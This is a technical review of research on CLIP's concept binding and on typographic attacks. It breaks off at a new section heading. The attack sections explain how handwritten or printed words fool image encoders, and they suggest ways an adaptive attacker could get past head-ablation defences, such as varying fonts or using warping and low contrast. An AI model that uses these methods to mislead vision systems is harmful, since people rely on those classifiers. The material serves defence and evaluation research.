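In *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026), Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, who also built LABCLIP, studied how CLIP composes the embedding of a scene. The way CLIP does this may explain why LABCLIP fails on unfamiliar colour-object pairings.

Their central notion is the binding function. Let $s$ be a scene, given as a list of objects with a colour and a shape each, let $x_s$ be a picture of it and $y_s$ its caption. With $f$ for the image encoder and $q$ for the text encoder, CLIP has two binding functions,

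$$B_{\text{img}}(s)=f(x_s),\qquad B_{\text{txt}}(s)=q(y_s).$$

CLIP's image encoder and text encoder can each be treated as a function that takes a description of a scene and returns an embedding. A probe only requires one of these functions to give different scenes recognisably different vectors. Matching images with captions requires the two functions to agree, including on scenes absent from both encoders' training data.

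### Scenes as sums of objects

Uselis and colleagues first estimated a vector $u_o$ for each object $o$ by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it. The other objects vary from scene to scene, so their influence largely averages out. They then tested whether the embedding of a two-object scene is close to the sum of its two object vectors, using

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_s\lVert f(x_s)-u_{o_1}-u_{o_2}\rVert^2}{\sum_s\lVert f(x_s)-\bar f\rVert^2},$$

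where $\bar f$ is the average embedding. A value of 1 means the sums reproduce the embeddings exactly, and 0 means they do no better than the average.

For captions, $R^2$ was 0.90, or 0.92 with separate averages for the first and second position in the scene. For PUG:SPARE images, it was 0.75, or 0.84 with separate averages. Encoders with random weights scored 0.47 to 0.69 on captions and 0.47 to 0.53 on images.

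A sum of objects can keep track of binding, but a sum of colours and shapes can't. To see this, split each object's vector into a part for its colour, a part for its shape and a remainder $r$:

$$u_{\text{red cube}}=u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{cube}}+r_{\text{red cube}}.$$

A red cube with a blue sphere and a blue cube with a red sphere contain the same colours and shapes. When one scene is subtracted from the other, those parts cancel and only the remainders survive:

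$$(r_{\text{red cube}}+r_{\text{blue sphere}})-(r_{\text{blue cube}}+r_{\text{red sphere}}).$$

A linear probe can therefore tell these scenes apart only by using the remainders, which are small. Colour and shape vectors alone, averaged separately for each position, reached an $R^2$ of 0.84 for captions and 0.71 for PUG:SPARE images. Full object vectors added only 0.08 and 0.13, but that was still enough for the probes to distinguish the scenes.

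### Swapping one object for another

If scenes really are sums, simple arithmetic should edit them. Uselis and colleagues took a scene's embedding, subtracted the vector of one object and added that of another,

$$\tilde z=f(x_s)-u_{o_1}+u_{o_1'},$$

and checked whether the nearest real embedding belonged to the intended scene. For example, subtracting "red cube" from a red cube with a green sphere and adding "blue cube" should lead to a blue cube with a green sphere. With the ViT-B/32 model this worked practically every time on CLEVR, 99 per cent of the time on captions, and 86 to 94 per cent of the time on PUG:SPARE. Object vectors taken from pictures of a single object also worked, with 97 per cent success on CLEVR.

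However, these headline figures cover only scenes whose two objects differ in both colour and shape. For scenes such as a red cube next to a red sphere, reported in an appendix, the success rate on CLEVR fell to 38 or 39 per cent, depending on the averaging method, and to about 10 per cent with the larger ViT-L/14. The rate for captions was higher, at 73 per cent. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the contributions of similar objects overlap and interfere. The additive account is therefore a good approximation for scenes whose objects have nothing in common, but a rather poor one when objects share a property, as they often do in photographs.

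### Subtracting concepts, subtracting objects

The team also tested which part of the embedding the probes depend on. They subtracted the vectors for either a scene's concepts (its colours and shapes) or its objects, then trained new probes on what was left. As a control, they permuted the labels so that a scene lost the vectors for the wrong concepts or objects. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for recognising concepts and then objects.

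| Subtracted | CLIP, captions | CLIP, images | Untrained, captions | Untrained, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 / 100 | 94 / 96 | 94 / 60 | 76 / 71 |
| The scene's concepts | 6 / 99 | 5 / 85 | 2 / 26 | 6 / 66 |
| The scene's objects | 5 / 4 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 4 / 0 |
| Wrong concepts | 92 / 99 | 99 / 97 | 87 / 68 | 74 / 72 |
| Wrong objects | 96 / 100 | 86 / 92 | 83 / 93 | 78 / 88 |

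Subtracting the concepts made colours and shapes nearly unreadable but spared most of the object recognition, while subtracting the objects destroyed both. The first result is the informative one, because nothing about the objects would have survived in a pure bag of words.

Subtracting each object's average embedding nearly guarantees the second result, whatever the encoder has learned. A linear probe relies on differences between the classes' average embeddings, and the subtraction removes those differences. Probe accuracy also collapses for the untrained encoders.

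In the permuted control, subtracting the wrong objects' vectors raised object recognition in untrained text encoders from 60 to 93 per cent. This is probably because each object always loses the same wrong vector, which marks the embedding with the object's identity in a way the new probe can detect. The control still shows that subtracting vectors of similar size is not enough to make the probes fail.

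The numbers in the first row are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that CLIP learned to bind. Even when the network's weights are random, a probe recognises objects with 60 per cent accuracy from captions and 71 per cent from images. Chance is close to zero, because the probe must rank both of the scene's objects above every absent one. A network with random weights still turns different scenes into different vectors, and a trained probe can classify many of them.

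Training clearly makes a difference for captions, where CLIP keeps 99 per cent after the concepts are removed and the untrained encoder keeps 26. For images, the gap is smaller, at 85 against 66. It is smaller still on PUG:SPARE, where an appendix table shows CLIP's object recognition falling from 88 per cent to 73, only five to seven points above the untrained encoder. Two-object scenes are probably too easy a test for images. The search for a single red sphere among up to 50 objects is better evidence, because Koishigarina and colleagues found that a classifier on an untrained CLIP stayed at chance on that task.

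### Reading a code and predicting it

This explains how probes can succeed on each encoder separately, but not why the binding information in the two encoders does not match. To investigate the mismatch, Uselis and colleagues asked whether CLIP builds its object vectors by a rule. They trained a small network to predict a scene's embedding from labels for the colours and shapes of its objects. They used between 10 and 90 per cent of the possible objects for training, and tested the network on scenes containing only the remaining objects. They then evaluated its predictions using probes trained on CLIP's real embeddings.

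The predicted embeddings contained the right concepts, with concept recognition above 80 per cent once the network was trained on more than 30 per cent of the objects. But object recognition never reached 20 per cent for images and peaked at 21 per cent for captions. The team tried hidden layers of up to 4,096 units and chose the configuration with the best test score, so these figures, if anything, overstate the network's accuracy. Two methods based on decision trees did no better.

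LABCLIP's success on new scenes is consistent with this, because it had seen every object in those scenes during training. Its matrix only had to align the image code for "red cube" with the text code for "red cube", and because scenes are roughly sums of objects, the alignment carried over to new scenes. Reading a property out of an embedding is a different task from predicting how the encoder will represent it. If CLIP's code for each object is largely arbitrary, a matrix fitted to known objects is little help in predicting the code for an unknown one.

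As a toy example, suppose each concept is one number (red = 1, blue = 2, cube = 1, sphere = 3) and a scene is represented by the total over its two objects.

| Code for one object | Red cube and blue sphere | Blue cube and red sphere | Can the code for an unseen object be worked out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour plus shape | 2 + 5 = 7 | 3 + 4 = 7 | Yes |
| An arbitrary number | 4 + 9 = 13 | 6 + 2 = 8 | No |
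| Colour times shape | 1 + 6 = 7 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Yes |

Adding colour and shape gives 7 for both scenes, so the binding is lost. Arbitrary numbers distinguish the scenes, but there is no way to work out that a blue sphere's code is 9 without having seen one. Multiplication also distinguishes them (7 against 5), and it provides a rule for new combinations. The value for blue can be learned from blue cubes and the value for sphere from red spheres, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 for a blue sphere. Two encoders that both use this rule will assign blue spheres the same code even if neither was trained on one. Evidence from Uselis and colleagues suggests that CLIP's code is mostly additive (the first row), with some arbitrary coding (the second row) mixed in.

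*CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* supports this reading with a study of nine CLIP models. On synthetic scenes, accuracy fell steadily as the test moved from pairings seen in training to unseen ones. The paper also found a bias in ARO's attribution test. The correct captions contain pairings found in COCO 79.8 per cent of the time, compared with 41.8 per cent for the swapped captions, so a model fine-tuned on COCO can improve its score by preferring familiar pairings.

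Uselis and colleagues infer that the encoders can't align because their binding codes are hard to predict. They argue that many complicated functions fit the same training scenes, so two encoders are unlikely to learn the same one, whereas they would differ less if the rule were simple. This is plausible, but they did not test whether simplifying CLIP's binding code improves the match. Their rendered datasets are also small for learning a rule, with 24 combinations of colour and shape in CLEVR and 96 in PUG:SPARE.

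### Models that do learn a rule

The team trained pairs of transformers from scratch to find out whether any model with two separate encoders can learn such a rule. Each encoder had about 20 million parameters and produced embeddings of 512 numbers. In each pair, one encoded scenes of up to two objects, and the other encoded queries that named a single concept or object. The models matched scenes to queries by cosine similarity, as CLIP does with images and text. In the main experiments, both encoders received symbols instead of pictures or English.

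Binding carried over to unseen objects when training covered enough of the others. The models needed to see about half of the objects when there were 400 possible ones, and about 30 per cent when there were 2,500 or more. With 125,000 objects, the models did worse than chance on held-out objects at 30 per cent coverage but were nearly perfect at 40 per cent.

Small networks could predict the embeddings of these models, unlike CLIP's. Uselis and colleagues then compared three formulas for the scene embedding. Write $u_c$ for a learned vector for concept $c$, and $v_{i,c}$ for a second one that also depends on the object's position $i$. With colours $a_i$ and shapes $b_i$, and $\odot$ for multiplication number by number, the formulas are

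$$\begin{aligned}
\text{additive:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_i (u_{a_i}+u_{b_i}),\\
\text{products within objects:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_i (u_{a_i}+u_{b_i})+\sum_i v_{i,a_i}\odot v_{i,b_i},\\
\text{one product over the scene:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_i (u_{a_i}+u_{b_i})+v_{1,a_1}\odot v_{1,b_1}\odot v_{2,a_2}\odot v_{2,b_2}.
\end{aligned}$$

The additive formula recovered concepts but not objects. Both formulas with products recovered held-out objects, and the last one did best, especially when there were many possible objects. The toy example above corresponds to the middle formula, so it shows why multiplication helps but not which exact form fits these models best. Across about 500 trained models, the last formula fitted better when the model generalised better. The result held when the scene encoder worked from pixels, with noise and overlapping shapes. When the same formula was fitted to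 CLIP, object recognition was near zero.

Besides broad coverage, these models' training included hard negatives, which CLIP's lacked. The negatives were made by swapping concepts between objects, so a model that ignored binding was penalized at every step. The experiment shows that separate encoders and cosine similarity do not rule out binding, but not that broad coverage alone would have produced it. It suggests retraining the encoders on many more pairings, with swapped negatives, because a matrix fitted afterwards cannot supply a rule the encoders never learned. Nobody in this study tried that on CLIP itself.

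### Captions that make binding unnecessary

A rival explanation concerns the training captions. In *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025) trained small CLIP models on synthetic pictures of one or two handwritten digits, which let them control what the captions mentioned. Each digit had six attributes, including colour, size and rotation. To find realistic settings, they annotated 100 image-caption pairs from CC12M, a large web collection. About 95 per cent of the pictures had several objects, but the captions mentioned only about 60 per cent of the objects, with an average of 0.57 attributes each. About 90 per cent of the pictures had an object that stood out, which people tend to describe first.

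With these realistic settings, the models chose the correct caption over a colour-swapped one 50.5 per cent of the time, which is about chance, compared with 94.7 per cent with ideal settings. The ideal data had two objects in every picture and caption, an average of 3.5 attributes per object, and no preference for the object that stands out. Larger batches and embeddings raised accuracy to 100 per cent with the ideal settings but only to 54.7 per cent with the realistic ones. Binding got worse when the average number of attributes rose above 3.5, probably because a long enough list of words identifies a picture without any binding.

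Gurung and colleagues then put the realistic values back one at a time, which shows what does the damage:

| Training data | Colour binding, per cent |
|---|---|
| All settings ideal | 94.7 |
| Realistic share of captions that mention both objects | 95.9 |
| Realistic share of pictures with two objects | 83.5 |
| Realistic preference for the object that stands out | 55.7 |
| Realistic number of attributes | 51.4 |

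The paper most emphasises the preference for prominent objects, but for colour the shortage of attributes did slightly more harm. NegCLIP-style hard negatives raised the figure for realistic data to 77.1 per cent, still well below the figure for ideal data. This may be partly because a caption that mentions no attributes has none to swap.

The fix is to filter or rewrite captions before training. Gurung and colleagues suggest occasionally leaving the most prominent object out of the caption and testing on real data how many attributes per object work best. They did not test rewritten captions on photographs, and they based the realistic settings on only 100 annotated pairs.

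This account fits well with that of Uselis and colleagues: one concerns what the encoders learned, the other why training did not push them to learn anything better. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, puts a number on that push. He considers a simplified loss with one wrong caption per image. Take any scoring method $S$ and replace it with $\bar S$, which gives the same score to all captions that use the same words. The loss rises by at most

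$$L(\bar S)-L(S)\le(\pi+\pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2+e^{-(\Delta-2R)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of wrong captions that are deliberate swaps, and $\pi_{\text{impl}}$ is the share that happen to use the same words as the right caption. The last term is negligible when captions with different words are easy to tell apart. If one wrong caption in 10,000 has the same words, binding can lower the loss by only about 0.00007, whereas guessing between two captions gives a loss of 0.69.

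### Can one space meet every demand?

A more radical explanation is that better training can't help, because no arrangement of vectors would do everything users want. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) list conditions for a perfect CLIP space, covering object recognition, binding, spatial relations and negation. They argue that a space that meets the conditions for object recognition can't meet those for any of the others.

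For binding the argument has two steps. An image of objects $x$ and $y$ should score higher with captions naming them than with captions naming anything absent. Kang and colleagues look for the vector that is as close as possible to the objects present and as far as possible from the rest, and find that it is the sum of the two objects' vectors, rescaled. Next, they treat a coloured object as the plain object plus a small shift towards the colour word. Write $X$ and $Y$ for the image embeddings of the two plain objects, $A$ and $B$ for the text embeddings of two colours, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the sizes of the shifts. Apart from rescaling, the two ways of pairing objects with colours then give

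$$(X+\alpha A)+(Y+\beta B)=(X+\beta B)+(Y+\alpha A).$$

Both sides add up the same four vectors, so swapping the colours changes nothing.

The problem is in the second step, which assumes that red shifts every object in the same direction. That makes the code colour plus shape, so the assumption itself removes the binding. Kang and colleagues show that adding random noise to the shift does not restore the binding, but a product code departs from a constant shift systematically. The first step is also stricter than the condition behind it, which requires only that present objects score higher than absent ones, not that the gap be as large as possible.

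In a direct reply, Lo keeps the requirement that present objects score higher than absent ones and adds that the right caption must beat every wrong one by some margin. He proves that suitable vectors exist for scenes with up to half as many objects as the embedding has dimensions, which is 256 objects for 512 dimensions. His list omits several of the original conditions, including those on negation, so the reply settles only the part of the dispute about binding.

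He also shows that sums of product codes can bind. The right caption scores higher than the swapped one by about $2/k$ for $k$ objects, and simulations with 4,096 numbers gave margins of 1.00, 0.50 and 0.25 for two, four and eight objects. However, a pure product code gives no signal for "car" when the colour is unknown, which is a good reason to keep an additive part as well, as all the formulas of Uselis and colleagues do.

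Lo's measurements on 18 existing text encoders make another explanation less likely, namely that the swapped captions are too close together to separate. The difference between an image's cosine similarities to two captions can't exceed the distance between the captions' embeddings. That distance averaged 0.29 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.30 for a SigLIP 2 model, about ten times the 0.03 difference in cosine similarity that is often enough for CLIP to decide between classes.

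Kang and colleagues conclude that retraining CLIP or projecting its embeddings can't repair it. For binding, LABCLIP's results on rendered scenes and the results from models trained from scratch are both evidence against this conclusion. Their own repair is still useful. It keeps the embeddings of all image patches and caption tokens, computes the cosine similarity of every patch with every token, and feeds the grid of similarities to a small convolutional network. Words such as "left of" get fixed random rows in the grid, because CLIP's own vectors for them carry little information. The encoders stay frozen, and training takes about 20,000 examples.

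When trained on COCO, this system raised accuracy on ARO's attribution test from 61.8 to 68.1 per cent, compared with 72.4 for NegCLIP. It raised accuracy on What'sUp, which tests spatial relations, from 30.5 to 63.7 per cent. On a CLEVR binding test it reached only 39.9 per cent, up from 20.2, where guessing gives 25. The system also needs more storage and makes search slower. A ViT-B/16 model cuts an image into 196 patches at the usual resolution, so a search engine would have to store nearly 200 vectors per image instead of one and run the network on every image-caption pair.

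*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a better argument for keeping the patches than the impossibility proof does. The paper measures how much a representation reduces uncertainty about which objects are present, using scenes of 18 coloured shapes and DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. Linear probes on the class token recovered 14 per cent of the information about the objects, probes that could multiply pairs of numbers recovered 45 per cent, and deep networks recovered 48.5 per cent. A probe that could select among the full set of patch tokens recovered 92 per cent.

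CLIP's image summaries also fell short in a related test with up to seven colours and seven shapes. Once the team accounted for which colours and shapes were present, ViT-L/14's summary, which combined the class token with an average of the patches, resolved 48 per cent of the remaining uncertainty, and 56 per cent at a higher image resolution. For two objects, then, the single vector holds enough binding information, and the main difficulty is matching it with text. In crowded scenes, much of that information may never reach the vector, and neither a matrix nor a better text encoder can restore what is missing.

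## Written words that override the picture

Written words in an image can add unwanted information to CLIP's image embedding that outweighs the rest. If someone sticks a note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as an iPod. Researchers call this a typographic attack. It is the opposite of what happens when CLIP attaches a colour to the wrong object, where the comparison between image and caption fails to use information about the scene.

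The term comes from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021), an OpenAI study of individual units inside CLIP. Some units responded to the same idea in several forms. One responded to both pictures of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another responded to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs, and laying dollar signs over a photo of a poodle made CLIP label the dog a piggy bank. According to the news site The Decoder, the team studied only RN50x4, one of the smaller early CLIP models.

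### How newer encoders fare

Later encoders resist these attacks better, but few are immune. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 scenes of an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The encoder labels each photograph with either the object's name or the word on the note, so guessing would be right half the time. As a control, the team painted over the writing in a second copy of each photograph.

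OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was right 99 per cent of the time on the control images and 40 per cent with the writing visible, which is worse than guessing. The same architecture trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of web images, scored 63 per cent, and Google's SigLIP models scored 81 to 90 per cent. Across all 99 encoders, the average drop was 26 points, and network size made no noticeable difference. The encoders tested did not include SigLIP 2.

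Training data matters a good deal. A ViT-B/16 model trained on an unfiltered pool of web images scored 89 per cent with the writing visible. The score was 71 per cent when the training set was limited to images from that pool that an OpenAI CLIP model had matched closely with their captions. The filter probably favoured pictures that contain the words of their own captions, since CLIP rates such pairs as close matches.

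### Where the word enters the network

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the image encoder that let written words affect its output. They studied five models trained on LAION-2B, ranging in size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. Their main test set was ImageNet-100-typo, which they made by printing a wrong class name at a random spot on each image in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each image therefore has two labels, one for the object and one for the printed word.

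At each layer, the team trained two linear probes on the class token, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. The object probe improved gradually. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, then improved abruptly in the second half of the network and ended above 99 per cent accuracy in all five models.

Both probes generally improved after a layer's attention step and got worse after its MLP. This fits the architecture, since only attention can move new information from the patches to the class token. The team therefore looked for the cause among the attention heads.

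### Choosing which heads to disable

To rank the heads, Hufe and colleagues measured how much of each head's attention falls on text. Let $A^{*}_{i,\ell,t}(x)$ be the attention weight from the class token to patch $t$ in head $i$ of layer $\ell$, for image $x$. Let $\mathbb{1}(t)$ be 1 if the patch contains text and 0 otherwise. The typographic attention score is

$$T_{i,\ell}=\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\frac{\sum_{t}\mathbb{1}(t)\,A^{*}_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_{t}A^{*}_{i,\ell,t}(x)}.$$

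Each fraction is the share of the head's attention to patches that lands on text. The team computed the score on 10,000 photographs with words printed across the bottom two rows of patches. ViT-B/16 has 14 rows, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give the text about 14 per cent. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The word probe's steep rise began only after the layers that contain these heads.

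A high score shows where a head attends but not what it passes on. The method, which the team also calls Dyslexify, therefore tests the heads by disabling them:

1. Rank all heads by score and start with an empty set.
2. Disable the next head together with those already in the set, and measure accuracy on attacked and on ordinary images.
3. If accuracy on attacked images does not rise, skip the head. Stop after ten skips in a row.
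4. If it does rise, but accuracy on ordinary images is now at least one point below the original model's, stop without adding the head.
5. Otherwise add the head to the set and return to step 2.

Disabling a head here means zero-ablating its contribution to the class token while letting it still update the patch tokens. Later layers receive the altered class token, so this ablation also captures indirect effects, which the ablations by Gandelsman and colleagues left out. The procedure selected 8 heads in ViT-B and between 24 and 29 in each of the larger models, at most a tenth of each model's heads.

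### Gains, costs and a simpler rival

The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent before and after the repair. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT consist mainly of photographs with notes stuck on or near objects. The last column shows the change in accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images, in percentage points.

| Model | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-typo | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
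| ViT-B | 56 → 68 | 54 → 85 | 58 → 73 | 47 → 67 | +0.6 |
| ViT-L | 54 → 71 | 51 → 61 | 62 → 76 | 52 → 72 | −0.2 |
| ViT-H | 53 → 68 | 46 → 72 | 49 → 71 | 54 → 75 | −0.3 |
| ViT-g | 50 → 62 | 58 → 67 | 55 → 72 | 47 → 69 | −0.7 |
| ViT-bigG | 61 → 73 | 48 → 68 | 47 → 69 | 62 → 79 | −0.3 |

The results on photographs matter most, because the team had selected the heads using printed overlays. They are noisy, though, since PAINT has only 110 images and Disentangling has 180. Accuracy on other ordinary images usually fell by less than one point, but ViT-L lost 1.7 points on aircraft and 1.2 on food. The repair is also incomplete, since ViT-B still scored only 67 per cent on attacked images afterwards, compared with 75 per cent on clean ones.

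In an older defence, *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) instead added one trained token to each class caption and left CLIP unchanged. Part of the training loss preserves the class names' original meaning. With the token at the start of the caption, average accuracy on real attack photographs rose from 47 to 63 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by one point. The image embeddings stayed the same, so they must still have contained usable information about the object.

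Hufe and colleagues compared Dyslexify with Defense-Prefix on ViT-L. Dyslexify did better on RTA-100 (71 per cent against 62) and PAINT (76 against 72), but much worse on Disentangling (61 against 83). Dyslexify needs no gradients, so it runs on a 24-gigabyte graphics card even for the largest models, whereas Defense-Prefix ran out of memory on models larger than ViT-L.

On the overlays, blurring the text works better than either. At a reviewer's suggestion, the team ran an off-the-shelf text detector on each image and blurred the text it found. This beat Dyslexify on ImageNet-100-typo for all five models, by between 2 and 11 points, and barely changed accuracy on ordinary images. The detector has to run on every image, whereas disabling heads adds no computation once they are chosen. The team tested blurring only on printed overlays, so it isn't clear how well it would work on handwriting.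 Still, it is a good first thing to try for anyone who only wants to protect a classifier.

The team also tried a medical model, WhyLesionCLIP, which is built on ViT-L and classifies photographs of skin lesions. They repeated the head selection using lesion images with printed labels. On one melanoma dataset, misleading text cut accuracy from 84 to 62 per cent, and disabling the selected heads raised it to 81. On another dataset, HAM10k, accuracy fell from 36 to 19 per cent and recovered only to 24. On images without misleading text, disabling the heads raised accuracy by 4.5 points on HAM10k and slightly on two other datasets, and lowered it by 0.3 points on the fourth.

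### Turning attention up and down

The word probe would score just as well if CLIP ignored the written word when matching images with captions, so its score can't show that the selected heads cause the wrong answers. Hufe and colleagues tested this by changing how those heads divide their attention.

Every head can attend to the class token itself as well as to the patches. The team set the attention to the class token to a chosen value $\alpha$ and rescaled the attention to the patches so that the total remained 1:

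$$A^{\alpha}=\Bigl[\alpha,\ (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A^{*}}{\lVert A^{*}\rVert}\Bigr].$$

At $\alpha=1$ the head takes nothing from the patches, and at $\alpha=0$ it takes everything from them. Raising $\alpha$ made the attacks on ImageNet-100-typo less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. The image and the rest of the network's weights stayed the same, so the change in CLIP's answers must have come from these heads. Because the effect runs in both directions, it is also unlikely that the ablation helped only by happening to damage the network in a useful way.

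The experiment lacks a comparison with other heads, which matters because disabling heads at random can also help. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, made that comparison for a related method of choosing heads. In each of five models, they disabled 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as their chosen set. Average accuracy on attacked images changed by −5 to +8 points, depending on the model, but the best random set raised accuracy by 16.5 points. Disabling the random sets also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 4 to 12 points.

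The heads Liu and colleagues chose gained 13 to 23 points and beat the best random draw on every model, though by only 0.2 points on the largest. This supports the general claim that a small group of late heads carries the written word, but it doesn't directly test the sets Dyslexify selected.

### A perfect score for the wrong reason

Hufe and colleagues also examined head 5 in layer 6, the ViT-B head with the highest typographic attention score. On images without text, it mostly attends to the class token and so adds little. When text is present, it shifts its attention to the patches. Its total attention to the patches could therefore be used to detect text.

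The team tested this by using that number to separate ImageNet-100-typo images from the originals. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher value than a random original. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The head's attention reached 0.887. A linear classifier trained for the same task reached 1.0, so it seems to be the better detector.

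The linear classifier labelled many ImageNet photographs as free of text even though they contained text such as watermarks and copyright tags, because it had learned to detect traces of how the team printed its overlays. But the head's attention was high for many of these photographs.

The worse detector scored higher because the labels recorded whether the researchers had added text to an image, not whether the image contained any. An original photograph with a watermark counted as clean, so the head lost points whenever it correctly responded to one, and even a perfect text detector would have scored below 1.0. Testing on held-out images does not reveal the problem, because they contain the same kind of overlay as the training images. The team noticed it by looking at photographs with naturally occurring text, although they don't report how many they checked.

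The same caution applies to the heads, which evidently respond to the look of writing, whether or not it forms words. In their November study, Liu and colleagues scored heads by their response to words placed in an image's margin, then replaced the words with scrambled letter shapes. The ranking of heads stayed almost the same in ViT-B/16 (correlation 0.98) and fairly similar in ViT-H/14 (0.79).

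In ViT-B/16, ranking heads by their response to a blank border predicted each head's effect on attacked images about as well as ranking them by their response to real words. Some of the heads that seem to read text may therefore only attend to borders. In ViT-H/14, the blank-border ranking did not predict these effects, so the heads' response is more specific to writing.

### What the repair gives up

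The heads that make CLIP vulnerable to misleading words also help it read useful ones. Hufe and colleagues tested this on IIIT5K, a collection of cropped images of words, by having CLIP pick the right word from a short list. Disabling the heads lowered accuracy from 56 to 25 per cent in ViT-B and from 75 to 54 per cent in ViT-bigG. The researchers recommend disabling them only where the danger of misleading text outweighs the value of reading, which rules out tasks such as recognising road signs.

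Liu and colleagues reduce the drop in accuracy on ordinary images by disabling a selected head only when its contribution is unusually large compared with its recorded contributions on images without text. With one of their two ways of choosing heads, this cut the average drop on ordinary images from 1.0 to 0.2 points, but accuracy fell from 70 to 68 per cent on RTA-100 and from 82 to 77 per cent on Disentangling. The method is unlikely to restore much of the lost ability to read, because it is still meant to disable the heads whenever an image contains text.

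Dyslexify also leaves the patch tokens unprotected. This does no harm in zero-shot classification, which uses only the class token. But many generative models, including LLaVA, use the patch tokens, which still encode the word written in the image.

No one has tested these defences against an attacker who adapts to them. Hufe and colleagues consider such a test infeasible because typographic attacks are not differentiable, so an attacker can't use gradients to improve them. That reason is weak, because an attacker could instead try hundreds of fonts, sizes and positions and keep whichever fools the repaired model most often. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own work and suggest that extreme warping or very low contrast might get past the selected heads.

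### Finding the heads with random directions

Dyslexify needs labelled images and many rounds of testing to choose its heads. In July, the same University of Virginia group published a method that needs neither. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) scores each head with random directions instead of a trained probe or dictionary.

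Let $v_j$ be the vector that a head copies from patch $j$, let $A_j$ be its attention to that patch, and let $s_j$ be the raw attention value before the softmax. For a random direction $u$, the method computes

$$V_j=\langle v_j,u\rangle,\qquad F=\sum_j A_jV_j,\qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}=A_j\,(V_j-F).$$

$F$ is the head's output along $u$. The derivative shows how much that output would grow if the head attended more to patch $j$. It is positive when the patch has more of whatever $u$ measures than the head's attention-weighted average. The method sets negative derivatives to zero, then takes the average $M^{+}$ over patches with text and the average $M^{-}$ over the others. The score for this direction is

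$$\frac{M^{+}}{M^{+}+M^{-}}.$$

The head's final score is the mean over all directions and images. The method considers only the last fifth of the layers and, within each layer, selects the heads that score more than one standard deviation above the layer's mean. It needs 1,280 images with words printed in the margins but no class labels, and it takes less than a minute per model on one graphics card. The repair then sets $\alpha=1$ in the selected heads, as in the attention experiment.

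The paper justifies random directions by treating them as lottery tickets. If one direction has probability $p$ of separating the text patches cleanly from the rest, a chance $P$ of finding at least one such direction requires

$$K\ge\frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

draws. With $p$ at 1 per cent, 459 draws give a 99 per cent chance. The method draws 16 directions per dimension, or 1,024 for a head in ViT-B/16.

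This argument doesn't fit the score, which averages over all directions rather than selecting particular ones. Suppose a head attends equally to a text patch with $V=3$ and an object patch with $V=1$. Then $F=2$, the derivatives are $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, and the score is 1. The opposite direction is equally likely and gives the text patch $-0.5$, the object patch $+0.5$ and a score of 0. The average is 0.5, the same as for a head that favors neither patch. The averaged score probably depends on how strongly a head attends to text patches and how much their contents vary. If so, the method is closer to Dyslexify's attention score than its theory suggests.

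It still works well. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five model sizes. Liu and colleagues ran Dyslexify on the same small sample of images that their own method uses, and the table also includes Dyslexify's originally published figures. IN-100-Text is their own test set, in which an image editor added wrong class names as neon signs, billboards and similar objects.

| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | IN-100-Text | Ordinary images |
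|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| Dyslexify, small sample | 67.0 | 67.6 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 81.3 |
| Dyslexify, published | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | – | 81.0 |
| Random directions | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

The lead over the published Dyslexify figures comes mainly from the three largest models. On ViT-L, Dyslexify did better on both RTA-100 and PAINT. Some results also depend on the random draw. The table's average for PAINT includes 79.6 per cent for ViT-bigG, but that model averaged 75.0 per cent over four repeated runs.

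The paper shows that few heads are involved. In ViT-H, disabling four raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 53 to 67 per cent. Disabling 15 raised it to 76 per cent, and disabling 24 brought no further gain.

### Much smaller gains in generative models

Liu and colleagues also applied the July method to the image encoders of three families of generative vision-language models. These encoders often have no class token, so they scored heads by their effect on the first patch token and set the selected heads' whole output to zero. They tested the models on RIO-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text.

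The gains ranged from 1.0 to 1.7 points for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 and were close to zero for InternVL3.5, although the abstract describes them as substantial. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy rose from 48.2 to 49.8 per cent. It answers about 95 per cent of the questions correctly without misleading text, so the repair recovered very little of the accuracy lost to the attack.

Even that small gain may have little to do with reading heads. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 3 12B in November, using heads chosen with a trained dictionary, and compared them with one random set of the same size. The random heads helped just as much on the easy and medium questions. The chosen heads did better only on the hard questions, by 28 correct answers out of 3,166, and the group does not claim that its selection beats chance in generative models.

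## Backgrounds and gender that sway classification

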